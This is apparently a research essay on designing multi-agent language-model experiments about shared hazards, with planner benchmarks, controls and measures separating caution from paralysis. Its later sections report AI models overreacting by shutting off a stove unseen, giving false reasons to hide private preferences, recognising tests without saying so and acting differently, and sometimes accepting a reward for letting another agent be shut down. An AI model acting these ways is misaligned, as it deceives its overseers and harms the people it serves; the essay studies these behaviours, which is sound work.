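Here a is the chance that the next test gives an alarm, which is 0.2 + 0.6p. The chance of harm changes from p to p⁺ after an alarm, or to p⁻ after an all-clear. The calculation is recursive because the cost of running a test depends on the best choice after its result.

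Each alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 4 and each all-clear divides them by 4. One alarm and one all-clear cancel out, so only the number of alarms minus the number of all-clears matters. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) explains that past results matter only through the current chance of harm, and that money already spent on tests is sunk, so it makes no difference.

Suppose the planner responds when alarms lead by two and stands down when all-clears lead by one. Let A be its expected cost at the start and B its expected cost when alarms lead by one. Standing down after one all-clear leaves a 14 percent chance of losing 240, or an expected cost of 34.3. So:

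- A = 10 + 0.44 × B + 0.56 × 34.3
- B = 10 + 0.636 × 120 + 0.364 × A

The solution is A = 80 and B = 115.5. The table uses these figures to check that the planner could not do better by choosing differently at any point.

| Alarms minus all-clears | Chance of harm | Cost of standing down | Cost of responding | Cost of testing again | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14% | 34.3 | 120 | 39.7 | Stand down |
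| 0 | 40% | 96 | 120 | 80 | Test |
| +1 | 73% | 174.5 | 120 | 115.5 | Test |
| +2 | 91% | 219.4 | 120 | 128.9 | Respond |

If the group starts with 240, this rule leaves it with 160 on average, compared with 144 if it never tests and stands down.

The advice to stop after one test holds only if the group can buy no more than two. In that case, a second test after an alarm is worth 8.7, less than its price. If the group can buy three or more, the second test is worth buying, because an all-clear returns the group's estimate to 40 percent and the group can still test again. The designer should therefore allow plenty of rounds or calculate the benchmark for the number available. Agents also need to know roughly how long the game will last, because the planner's choice can depend on it.

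A group that buys one test and follows the result keeps 158 on average, only 2 less than the planner, which follows the best rule. An experimenter would need a very large number of games to tell these two rules apart from payoffs alone, but could see the difference at once in what the groups do after a first alarm.

Even the planner often gets a bad outcome. It buys 1.7 tests on average, fails to respond to 24 percent of real hazards and responds to 5 percent of harmless ones. A disaster in one run is therefore weak evidence that the group made a mistake.

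### How a cost of delay changes the rule

Delay can cost the same whether or not the hazard is real, for example if the brewery's workers stand idle while the group waits. This has the same effect as making each test more expensive. If a test and its delay together cost more than 12.8, the planner should respond after a single alarm. If they cost more than 24, it should not test at all.

Delay can also let a real hazard do damage. Suppose that each test takes a day and a real hazard does a tenth of its damage, or 24, in that time. After an alarm, the hazard is probably real, so another day of testing would probably add to the damage. The planner should run one test and act on the result, for an expected loss of 89.7. A group that still waited for alarms to lead by two would expect to lose 97.4, slightly more than the 96 it would expect to lose by ignoring the hazard from the start.

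A hazard that does damage faster can lead the planner to stand down instead of responding sooner. If a real hazard does damage of 44 during each test, even the first test is no longer worthwhile at a 40 percent chance of harm. The planner then stands down without testing, because the expected loss from the hazard is smaller than the loss from responding immediately. At a 60 percent chance, it would respond without testing.

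A reversible response can give the group more time to test. Suppose the group can close the main temporarily for 2 a day, preventing all damage while it stays closed. A day of testing then costs 12 in total, which is below 12.8, so the planner goes back to waiting for alarms to lead by two. The temporary closure lowers its expected cost from 89.7 to 83.4.

But a cheap temporary measure can also make the permanent response unnecessary. In a 12-day game, the group could keep the main closed throughout for 24 instead of paying 120 for the permanent response. To prevent this, the program should lift any temporary closure at the end and, if the hazard is real, apply its remaining damage.

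### Creating ambiguity

The planner has so far faced risk rather than ambiguity, because it has known that the hazard has a 40 percent chance of being real. A designer can remove that knowledge in three ways.

The simplest way to make the danger poorly understood is to list the possible states of the water in the prompt without their probabilities. The agents can't learn the odds from earlier games if they keep no memory between games. But the designer then doesn't know what odds the agents act on instead. One model may treat the states as equally likely, while another may have learned from its training text that most alarms are false. The two would then behave differently even if they handled ambiguity in the same way.

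Another way is to tell the agents how the program sets the odds, but this can easily turn ambiguity back into risk. If the program first picks a chance of harm from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely, and then uses that chance to decide whether the hazard is real, the overall chance is 50 percent. Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, found that most students and policymakers combined two stages of known odds in this way when the arithmetic was simple, but not when one stage was subjective. Language models may well combine known odds too. To keep the ambiguity, at least one stage must have no known odds, as when Dannenberg and colleagues let a participant who did not know the purpose choose the pattern of balls.

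Another problem is that agents in a long game may learn the odds from what they see. *Generating Ambiguity in the Laboratory* (Stecher, Shields and Dickhaut, 2011) presents a method that prevents this. It draws numbers from a distribution with no finite quantiles or moments, so there is no usable median or average to estimate. Neither the participants nor the experimenter can learn the distribution, however many draws they see. The method would work better for setting the size of a loss or the timing of a failure than for deciding whether something is harmful or harmless.

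The designer can also give the agents rival models of the hazard. For example, one laboratory's model might put the chance of harm at 20 percent and another's at 60 percent, with nothing to show which laboratory is more reliable. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes risk within a model, ambiguity about which model to use, and the possibility that none of the models is correct. A designer could add the third layer by including a state that neither laboratory has considered.

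Rival models are probably the best starting point, because the designer knows exactly which probabilities the agents have seen. The effect of test results depends on how the models differ. If they differ only in the starting chance of harm, test results bring their estimates closer together. For example, two more alarms than all-clears move estimates of 20 and 60 percent to 80 and 96 percent. If both models start at 40 percent but one puts test accuracy at 80 percent and the other at 60 percent, the same results move their estimates apart, to 91 and 60 percent.

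### Judging a group that does not know the odds

Without agreed odds, no single rule is best, but the designer can still work out what the planner would do under each starting probability consistent with the evidence. The table shows the results for three of these probabilities, assuming that tests are right 80 percent of the time and that delay carries no penalty.

| Starting chance of harm | All-clears lead by 2 | All-clears lead by 1 | Level | Alarms lead by 1 | Alarms lead by 2 |
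|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stand down | Stand down | Stand down | Test | Respond |
| 40% | Stand down | Stand down | Test | Test | Respond |
| 60% | Stand down | Test | Test | Respond | Respond |

Doing nothing before the first test is defensible, because a planner who started at 20 percent would also stand down. When alarms lead by one, doing nothing is not the right choice in any row of the table, although another test is right in two. When alarms lead by two, responding is right in every row, so another test is over-exploration. Delay should count as paralysis only if it is wrong under every reasonable rule. In this version, a quiet round does no harm, so delay counts only if it lasts until the end of the game. If delay carried a penalty, the designer would recalculate the table and could fault a group sooner.

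The list should also include a worst-case rule, which judges each plan by the starting chance that makes it look worst. In this game, the rule matches the 60 percent row, because a response costs 120 whether or not the hazard is real, so the worst case is always the highest chance of harm. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, point out that worst-case reasoning changes behaviour only if each state is better for one action and worse for the other.

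A designer can give the group reason to fear both an unnecessary closure and a missed danger by making false alarms more expensive. Suppose an unnecessary closure costs 160, because customers demand compensation, while a necessary one still costs 120. If the group responds without testing, the worst case is the 20 percent chance of harm, for an expected cost of 152. If it stands down, the worst case is the 60 percent chance, for an expected cost of 144.

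Auster and colleagues show that fearing both mistakes can make a decision-maker test for too long or stop too early. In their example, a biotech company is looking for proof that a drug works. After a long search without success, a worst-case planner keeps looking when an ordinary planner would give up, because it worries that the drug works and the company has just been unlucky. Early in the search, it worries instead that the drug doesn't work and the search will waste money. If it foresees that it will later search for too long, it may stop well before an ordinary planner would. A group could therefore look indecisive or hasty while following a consistent rule.

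These results still limit how long a planner can acceptably delay. In the model, the worst-case planner keeps searching only until a planner with the most hopeful starting belief in its range would also stop. Epstein and Ji use a different form of the worst-case rule and likewise find that the worst-case planner should stop and choose an action if planners with each of the possible starting beliefs would all stop and choose that action.

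Epstein and Ji show that a worst-case planner may be right to stop even when every ordinary planner would keep testing. In one of their examples, an urn contains either 37.5 or 62.5 percent red balls, and a player can pay to learn more before betting on a colour or taking a safer bet on another urn. The worst-case player pays to learn if the chance that red is more common lies between 48 and 52 percent, but takes the safer bet immediately if the range is 47.5 to 52.5 percent. A designer who checked only ordinary planners could therefore wrongly fault a group for refusing a test.

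### What existing environments include

Several environments already have some of these parts. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) adapted the board game Port of Mars in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*. They first presented the adaptation at a 2024 workshop as *A Generative Port of Mars*. Five agents live in a settlement on Mars and divide their time between maintaining it and earning points for themselves. Each round brings events such as crop failures, drawn from a deck whose contents the agents do not know. If the settlement collapses, everyone loses all their points.

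Slumbers and colleagues chose this game partly because it includes surprises with unknown odds and because little has been written about it that a model could have memorised. The settlement survived in 81 percent of games when agents could hold meetings and 71 percent when they could not. Some selfish leaders told the others that the settlement came first while privately planning to contribute as little as possible.

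Those results come from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now obsolete, but the design is still useful. Its main gap is that agents cannot spend resources to find out what is coming. The five roles also have the same payoff structure, so the differences between agents come mainly from descriptions of how much they care about others. Without a planner benchmark, nobody can tell whether a settlement that survived had spent too much on maintenance.

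Concordia, a text-based simulator, puts more emphasis on separate interests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with five types of scenario. In one, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must also satisfy their own villagers. In another, friends choose a pub without knowing which ones have closed. The contest placed each agent in groups mostly of its own copies and in groups mostly of other agents. A designer could use the same arrangement to check whether one stubborn agent can stall a group that otherwise works well.

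Smith and colleagues scaled each score from 0, the lowest possible in its scenario, to 1, the highest, and the average was 0.43. The agents, which all ran on the small model Gemma 2, could therefore have done better. The average does not show how much better a planner with the same information could have done, because the highest possible score may require knowledge that nobody had.

HomeLoop is the closest match for testing and action. A smoke alarm has gone off, and the cause may be a sensor fault, ordinary cooking, an overheating pan or a pan fire. The agent can look through a camera, send a robot, switch off the stove or call the emergency services, and every action has a downside. In the heating-pan task, the pan ignites 170 seconds after the alarm unless the agent prevents it.

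ElMallah and colleagues found more overreaction than neglect. Of 122 failed runs across six models, 42 included a forbidden intervention and 16 lacked a required one. GPT-6 Astra switched off the stove within about half a second, before looking at the scene, whether a pan was on fire or a resident was cooking. Gemma 4 31B underreacted, making only one of 20 required emergency calls.

The models usually had time to look before acting. Those that always took a picture before switching off the stove or the water main typically did so within 17 to 25 simulated seconds, well before a heating pan would ignite. But the scoring may exaggerate how bad overreaction is. Switching off a stove unnecessarily for a few seconds is a small, reversible mistake, yet HomeLoop fails a run for it just as it does for a missed fire. A planner that minimised expected harm might accept some unnecessary shutoffs to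 reduce the risk of missing a fire.

HomeLoop also hides each action's cost from the agent in its main runs. When ElMallah and colleagues showed the costs, Astra's total action cost fell, but it passed 10 tasks instead of 12, partly because it left laundry in the dryer to save effort. The comparison used one run per task, so the difference may be due to chance. A designer who wants to compare agents with a planner has to show them the action costs anyway, and should make the penalty for leaving the job undone equally clear.

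| Environment | Unknown odds | Factions | Paid tests | Irreversible action | Known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Mars | Yes, a hidden deck of events | Partly, own points and personas | No | No, though collapse ends the game | No |
| Concordia contest | Partly, unexpected pub closures | Yes | No | Not a tested feature | Only the best and worst possible scores |
| HomeLoop | Yes, no odds given for the causes | No, one agent | Yes | Yes, such as an emergency call | Yes, set by the true cause |
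| Huynh and colleagues | No | Yes, own cash | No | Only payments into the pool | Yes |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | No | Yes, own payoff | No | No | Yes |
| *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* | No shared disaster | Partly, own and team rewards | Yes | The final choice | Yes |

None of these environments combines ambiguity, factions, paid tests and irreversible action. HomeLoop lacks only factions, which its designers could add by giving each resident of the house their own agent, with separate penalties for a false alarm and a fire. They would also have to replace the fixed checks with a benchmark based on what the agents could have known.

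A simpler text game would make that benchmark easier to calculate. The designer could start with known odds and equal payoffs, confirm that a scripted planner earns the expected 160, and then add factions and ambiguity one at a time. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) recommends a similar order, based on a year of work with a university's emergency team, whose members took simulations seriously only when they could check the results against reality. HomeLoop also shows why one version of the game is not enough. Gemma passed 60 percent of a set of tasks in the original house but only 42 percent of the same tasks in ten other homes. In seven of the eight homes that included the cooking task, it switched off the stove while the resident was cooking, which it had not done in the main runs in the original house.

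## Measuring whether a group was cautious or paralysed

An experimenter who has a planner benchmark for every state of the evidence can say what a group should have done in a particular game. But a single game in which the group did not act does not show whether it would have acted on stronger evidence.

Scoring a group by the share of games it survives favours overreaction and can hide paralysis. In the water-main game with a 40 percent chance of harm, a group that always responds survives every time, while the planner survives about 90 percent of the time because it sometimes believes a false all-clear. If the chance of harm is only 5 percent, the planner does nothing and survives 95 percent of the time, but a group that would have ignored any number of alarms survives just as often.

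Average delay is no better. Suppose one group responds on day 2 to harmful hazards and on day 6 to harmless ones, while another does the reverse. If both kinds of hazard are equally common, both groups average four days. Games in which a group never responds also have no delay to average. If the experimenter leaves them out, a group that responds quickly in one game and never responds in nine others will look fast.

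### Two games with the same opening

A better test is to run games in pairs. Both games in a pair begin with the same payoffs, messages and evidence, such as a single alarm that puts the chance of harm at 73 percent. The hazard then turns out to be harmful in one game and harmless in the other, and later test results reflect the difference. A cautious group waits in both games at first, then behaves differently in each as the evidence comes in. A paralysed group keeps waiting in both, and an alarmist group acts in both.

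In this table, the planner's figures come from the rule for the water-main game, and the other three rows are invented.

| Group | Responded when the hazard was harmful | Responded when it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 95% | 24% |
| Cautious (invented) | 88% | 20% |
| Paralysed (invented) | 8% | 6% |
| Alarmist (invented) | 98% | 95% |

The planner responds to 24 percent of the harmless hazards because every game here starts with an alarm, so one more false alarm is enough to make it respond. A group that responds to harmless hazards at the same rate is therefore not making a mistake.

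If agents have to buy their evidence, a group that never buys a test sees the same thing in both games and has no reason to behave differently. To distinguish this failure to gather evidence from a failure to act, the experimenter can also run pairs of games in which a free test result arrives every round and each round of waiting costs the group 10, the former price of a test. The planner's rule stays the same.

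The server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues distinguished the two in a similar way. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that had received only a reminder of the rules never tried the recovered server unprompted, but all of them chose it once they saw a record of another agent's success there. They were willing to act on evidence that they had failed to look for themselves.

Running equal numbers of harmful and harmless games makes the two easy to compare, but it does not reflect how common each kind is. After one alarm, any average loss should give harmful games a weight of 73 percent and harmless games 27 percent.

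### What to measure in each pair

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Excess delay | Rounds between the planner's response and the group's, given the same evidence |
| Missed dangers | Share of harmful hazards to which the group never responds |
| False alarms | Share of harmless hazards to which it responds |
| Late tests | Tests bought after the planner would have stopped |
| Wasted effort | Money spent once nothing can change the outcome |
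| Response slope | How quickly the chance of a response rises as alarms accumulate |

Excess delay applies only when the planner would have responded. The experimenter should report early responses separately, because otherwise a group that acts two rounds too early in one game and two rounds too late in the next would have an average delay of zero. If the agents do not know the odds, the experimenter should count delay only from the round by which every reasonable planner would have acted.

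Wasted effort is the easiest measure to interpret, because no attitude to risk can justify spending after the outcome is settled. Two of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested spent heavily at that stage.

To estimate the slope, let x be the number of alarms minus the number of all-clears. The experimenter can fit the chance that a group responds to this curve:

1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − m)))

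Here b is the slope and m is the lead at which half of the groups respond. Paralysed and alarmist groups both have slopes near zero, but a paralysed group rarely responds and an alarmist group nearly always does. The midpoint m is also needed because a group with a steep slope can still respond later than the planner would. If a group responds sharply only when alarms lead by four, the chance of harm is already 99.4 percent, and the planner would have acted at 91 percent.

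It also helps to score each decision by how much it raises the group's expected cost, assuming the planner makes all later decisions. In the water-main game, responding when alarms and all-clears are equal in number adds 40, and standing down after one alarm adds 59. Buying another test when alarms outnumber all-clears by two adds 8.9, a little less than the price of the test, because the result still has some value. The sum of these increases over a game equals, on average, the group's shortfall from a planner with the same evidence. The individual increases show which decisions caused the shortfall, and they depend less on luck than the final payoffs do.

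### Dividing the loss among its causes

A group can fall short because its members did not share what they knew, because their interests conflicted, or because they made poor choices even allowing for those two limits. Comparing four policies separates these causes.

Suppose six agents face the usual 40 percent chance of losing 240, share all losses and response costs equally, and can buy at most one test. One agent also has a free meter reading as accurate as the test but never mentions it. The last two rows give invented results for two observed groups.

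| Policy | Expected cost | Change from the policy before it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with all the evidence | 72 | – |
| Planner with only the shared evidence | 82 | +10, from the unshared reading |
| Selfish agents in equilibrium, with the shared evidence | 96 | +14, from conflicting interests |
| Observed group that usually buys the test | 84.8 | −11.2, from the agents' behaviour |
| Observed group that always responds (also compared with equilibrium) | 120 | +24, from the agents' behaviour |

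The planner with all the evidence acts on the free reading and buys nothing, while the planner without that reading buys the test for 10. Selfish agents do not buy the test, which costs 10 and saves its buyer only 4, so they do nothing about the hazard.

In the first observed group, an agent buys the test in 80 percent of games, and the group follows the result. The group's last step is negative because its agents cooperate more than the equilibrium predicts, which recovers most of what conflicting interests would have lost. This can happen because the equilibrium describes what selfish agents would do, and real agents can do better as a group. The steps still add up to the gap between 84.8 and 72, since 10 + 14 − 11.2 = 12.8.

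The division is less clear when a game has several equilibria. In the collective-risk game at 90 percent risk, players expect to keep 4 units each in the equilibrium where nobody contributes and 20 in the equilibrium where they reach the target. A group whose players keep 20 each has gained 16 per player over the first equilibrium and nothing over the second, so the experimenter should report the step for both.

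Conflicting interests can also affect the first step, because an agent may hide a reading on purpose. Running the same game with shared payoffs would show how much less often agents leave readings unreported when none of them gains from it.

### Controls

| Control | What the experimenter changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | One agent gets all the evidence and the whole group's payoff | The model waits even without partners |
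| Aligned interests | Every agent gets an equal share of the group's payoff | The delay does not need a conflict |
| Zero hazard | The prompt says that no harm is possible | Agents pay out of habit |
| Scripted partners | Programs with fixed rules fill the other seats | Agents miss a best choice that the experimenter can calculate |
| Mixed models | Different models share a group | The result depends on copies thinking alike |
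| Reworded prompts | The rules stay the same but the wording changes | The wording drives the behaviour |
| Reversed default | The main closes unless the agents vote to keep it open | Agents prefer whatever requires no action |
| Belief questions | Separate calls ask how likely harm is and what others will do | Agents misread the evidence, or read it correctly and ignore it |
| Invented hazard | Agents face a danger with no counterpart in their training text | Agents were repeating a familiar response |

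The reversed default is useful because language models may have a strong omission bias, a preference for harm that comes from doing nothing over harm that comes from acting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites research that found an omission bias of 45 percentage points in language models and 5 in people. A group with this bias would look cautious if it had to vote to close the main, but reckless if it had to vote to keep it open.

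Rewording the rules can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, one paraphrase cut Grok's average payment from 35.1 units to 20.6, about a fair share, while the other four models hardly changed. If the experimenters had used only that version, Grok's overpayment would have been much harder to see.

Questions about agents' beliefs belong in separate calls because answering them could change how the agents play. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes an alternative method, recording a model's internal activity while it chooses a move and looking for its beliefs there. The study treats forming beliefs from observations and acting on those beliefs as separate steps, either of which can go wrong.

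The experimenter needs to know that the agents can follow the game before interpreting any of these results. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested this for an imaginary race between AI companies. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. An agent like this could appear paralysed because it had lost count of the alarms on a water main.

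Invented hazards make this check more important. Pham and colleagues also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. Some stories changed the model's choices when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the game was identical. The model also failed its comprehension test in this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5 percent of the time. An unfamiliar hazard may therefore test how well an agent handles strange labels instead of how it responds to danger.

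### Counting games instead of agents

Agents in the same game see the same history and react to one another, so their choices are not independent. If six copies of one model play 20 games, they produce 120 sets of choices. But if the copies in each game always act alike, there are only 20 independent observations. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between agents in the same game, the 120 sets are equivalent to 120/(1 + 5ρ) independent ones. For a response rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 120 independent observations and 22 with 20.

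The right unit of analysis is therefore the game, or the pair of games when two share an opening. Both Huynh and colleagues and Pham and colleagues analysed their results this way. Pham and colleagues also treated a whole race as contaminated if one reply was unreadable, because the substitute move would affect every later round. An experimenter should also use many different openings, because fifty pairs that all begin with the same alarm and the same messages test only one situation.

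Many of the experiments on shared hazards had ten groups per condition, which is enough to detect only large differences. An experimenter needs about 60 games with a harmful hazard for each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing one that responds to 90 percent of such hazards from one that responds to 70 percent.

### Whether agents can stand in for people

A group of agents may match a group of people on average and still behave differently. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had nine open-weight models play a cooperation game that people had already played on a large network. They then studied Llama 4 more closely because its average was closest to the human average.

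On the regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds and Llama 4 agents in 29 percent. Individual cooperation rates varied more among people (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points) than among the agents (7 points). The agents also reacted differently from people to their neighbours' choices. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the group's cooperation fluctuate more like that of people, but did not correct how the remaining agents made decisions.

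This narrow spread matters for a shared hazard because one unusually alarmed or stubborn member can decide the outcome for the group. If individual rates follow a bell curve, the most cooperative of six people in that game would cooperate about 58 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the most cooperative of six agents. A simulation that matches people's average rate could therefore greatly underestimate how often somebody acts alone or blocks an agreement.

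Pham and colleagues found a similar problem with newer models. In each round of their two-player race, each company could develop slowly and safely or take a faster, unsafe route. The leader at the end won a prize but could lose everything if it had taken too many risks. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe route 56 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time. But people responded mainly to their opponent's last move, and the model showed no such pattern. When the researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven common types, people's play included all eleven and Claude Opus 5's included only two. Rare types were easier to miss in the models, because there were only 60 sequences from each model and 340 from people. Even so, 60 sequences would normally include more than two types if Opus 5's play were as varied as people's.

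Models can also differ from people in how their behaviour changes over time. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by Teo (2026), people's contributions to a public good fell over ten rounds, while those of Qwen 2.5 models stayed level or rose. The Qwen models also did not respond to the approaching end of the game. At least one other model does, as Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games through round nine of ten and never in the last round.

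None of these differences matters when experimenters want to predict the agents themselves rather than people.

### Whether agents recognise a test

Agents might behave differently if they realise they are in an experiment. A scenario about a water main that comes with numbered rounds and a table of payoffs is obviously a test, but researchers need those numbers to calculate a planner benchmark.

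Experimenters cannot rely on agents to say when they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic similarly says in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of tests is "not always verbalized".

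Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable alternative. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that signals inside six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones but barely predicted which outputs mentioned a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* suggests that such signals mostly reflect the standard format of benchmark questions. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without saying so in words. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

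Awareness of being tested can also change behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39 percent of the others. That difference might come from the episodes, since some hazards may look more like tests. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it compared the same prompts with and without a note saying they were part of an evaluation. For almost all the models, the note reduced the influence of the model's own values on its answers.

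Awareness of being tested does not always make models safer. In one *SayDo* episode, a model considered refusing a dangerous instruction, but decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* likewise warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they think nothing real is at stake.

Pairing the games partly protects the results from agents' suspicion that they are being tested. Both games in a pair look equally artificial, so suspicion alone cannot explain why a group responds to harmful hazards and not to harmless ones. It might still raise or lower the overall response rates, so those remain open to doubt. An experimenter could add the note from *Value Leakage* to half of the pairs, but if it made no difference, the agents might already have recognised the test.

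More realistic tests would help. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks*, GPT-5.2 recognised existing tests as tests 99.72 percent of the time, and recreating real use greatly reduced that rate. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) says that replaying real conversations brings models' awareness of being tested close to its level in ordinary use. That method needs records of real incidents, and few will exist for groups of agents facing a shared hazard. An experimenter could instead put the alarm into a long record of routine meter readings and present the payoffs as invoices and contracts.

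### Whether stated reasons explain choices

Agents' messages may not show whether a group was cautious or paralysed, because agents often give reasons other than their real ones. In *Trilemma* (2026), Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi simulated a company in which personal agents assigned staff to two tasks. Two employees had privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, but one of them had to. Their agents were instructed to keep such information private, while the agent leading the discussion kept asking for reasons.

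Of the 135 agents running on open-weight models that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 gave a false reason or presented a true but minor one as decisive. Most of the discussions ended without a valid assignment because neither agent would give way. Someone reading only the messages would have seen a dispute about skills and schedules.

The experiment made it impossible to be honest, keep the secret and get the employee's preferred task all at once, so 107 in 135 is not a normal rate of deception. But the brewery's agent could be in a similar position if it wanted to protect a batch and had been told not to discuss production. It might ask for another test and blame the sensor.

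An agent's private reasoning is more informative than its messages, but it can be incomplete. *Value Leakage* found that models' values influenced their answers without the models saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that how well a model's reasoning reflects a preference depends on whether the model learned of it from the user, through a tool, or in some other way. Changing the payoffs is a more reliable check. For example, an experimenter could remove the brewery's batch and see whether the brewery's agent still asks for tests.

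### How far results carry to newer models

Few of the experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

| Behaviour | Newest or strongest models tested |
|---|---|
| Paying to avert a hazard with a known target | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Copying others' contributions to a hidden threshold | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Checking whether a failed server has recovered | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
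| Acting on another agent's discovery | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Sharing resources among separate users | Claude Opus 5 |
| Handling a household emergency alone | GPT-6 Astra |

The work on contributions, which is the closest to free-riding on a shared hazard, therefore used mostly small or inexpensive models. This may matter because behaviour does not change steadily from one model generation to the next. Affonso had 25 models play 38 games and found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

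By contrast, the models were fairly similar in how well they coordinated and how many steps ahead they reasoned. Results that follow from the incentives may therefore carry over better than results that depend on a model's tendencies. A stronger model should still work out that a selfish agent loses by paying for the test on its own, but whether it pays anyway depends on its training and instructions. Mistakes in arithmetic or in tracking the game are the least likely to carry over.

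One experiment with stronger models suggests that habits will still matter. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol could gain 100 credits by letting another agent be shut down. It usually declined, but its choice depended heavily on how the prompt described the other agent, and it accepted at high rates for two of the descriptions.

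OpenAI similarly warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. An organisation that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore repeat the paired games, including games with the other parties' models.
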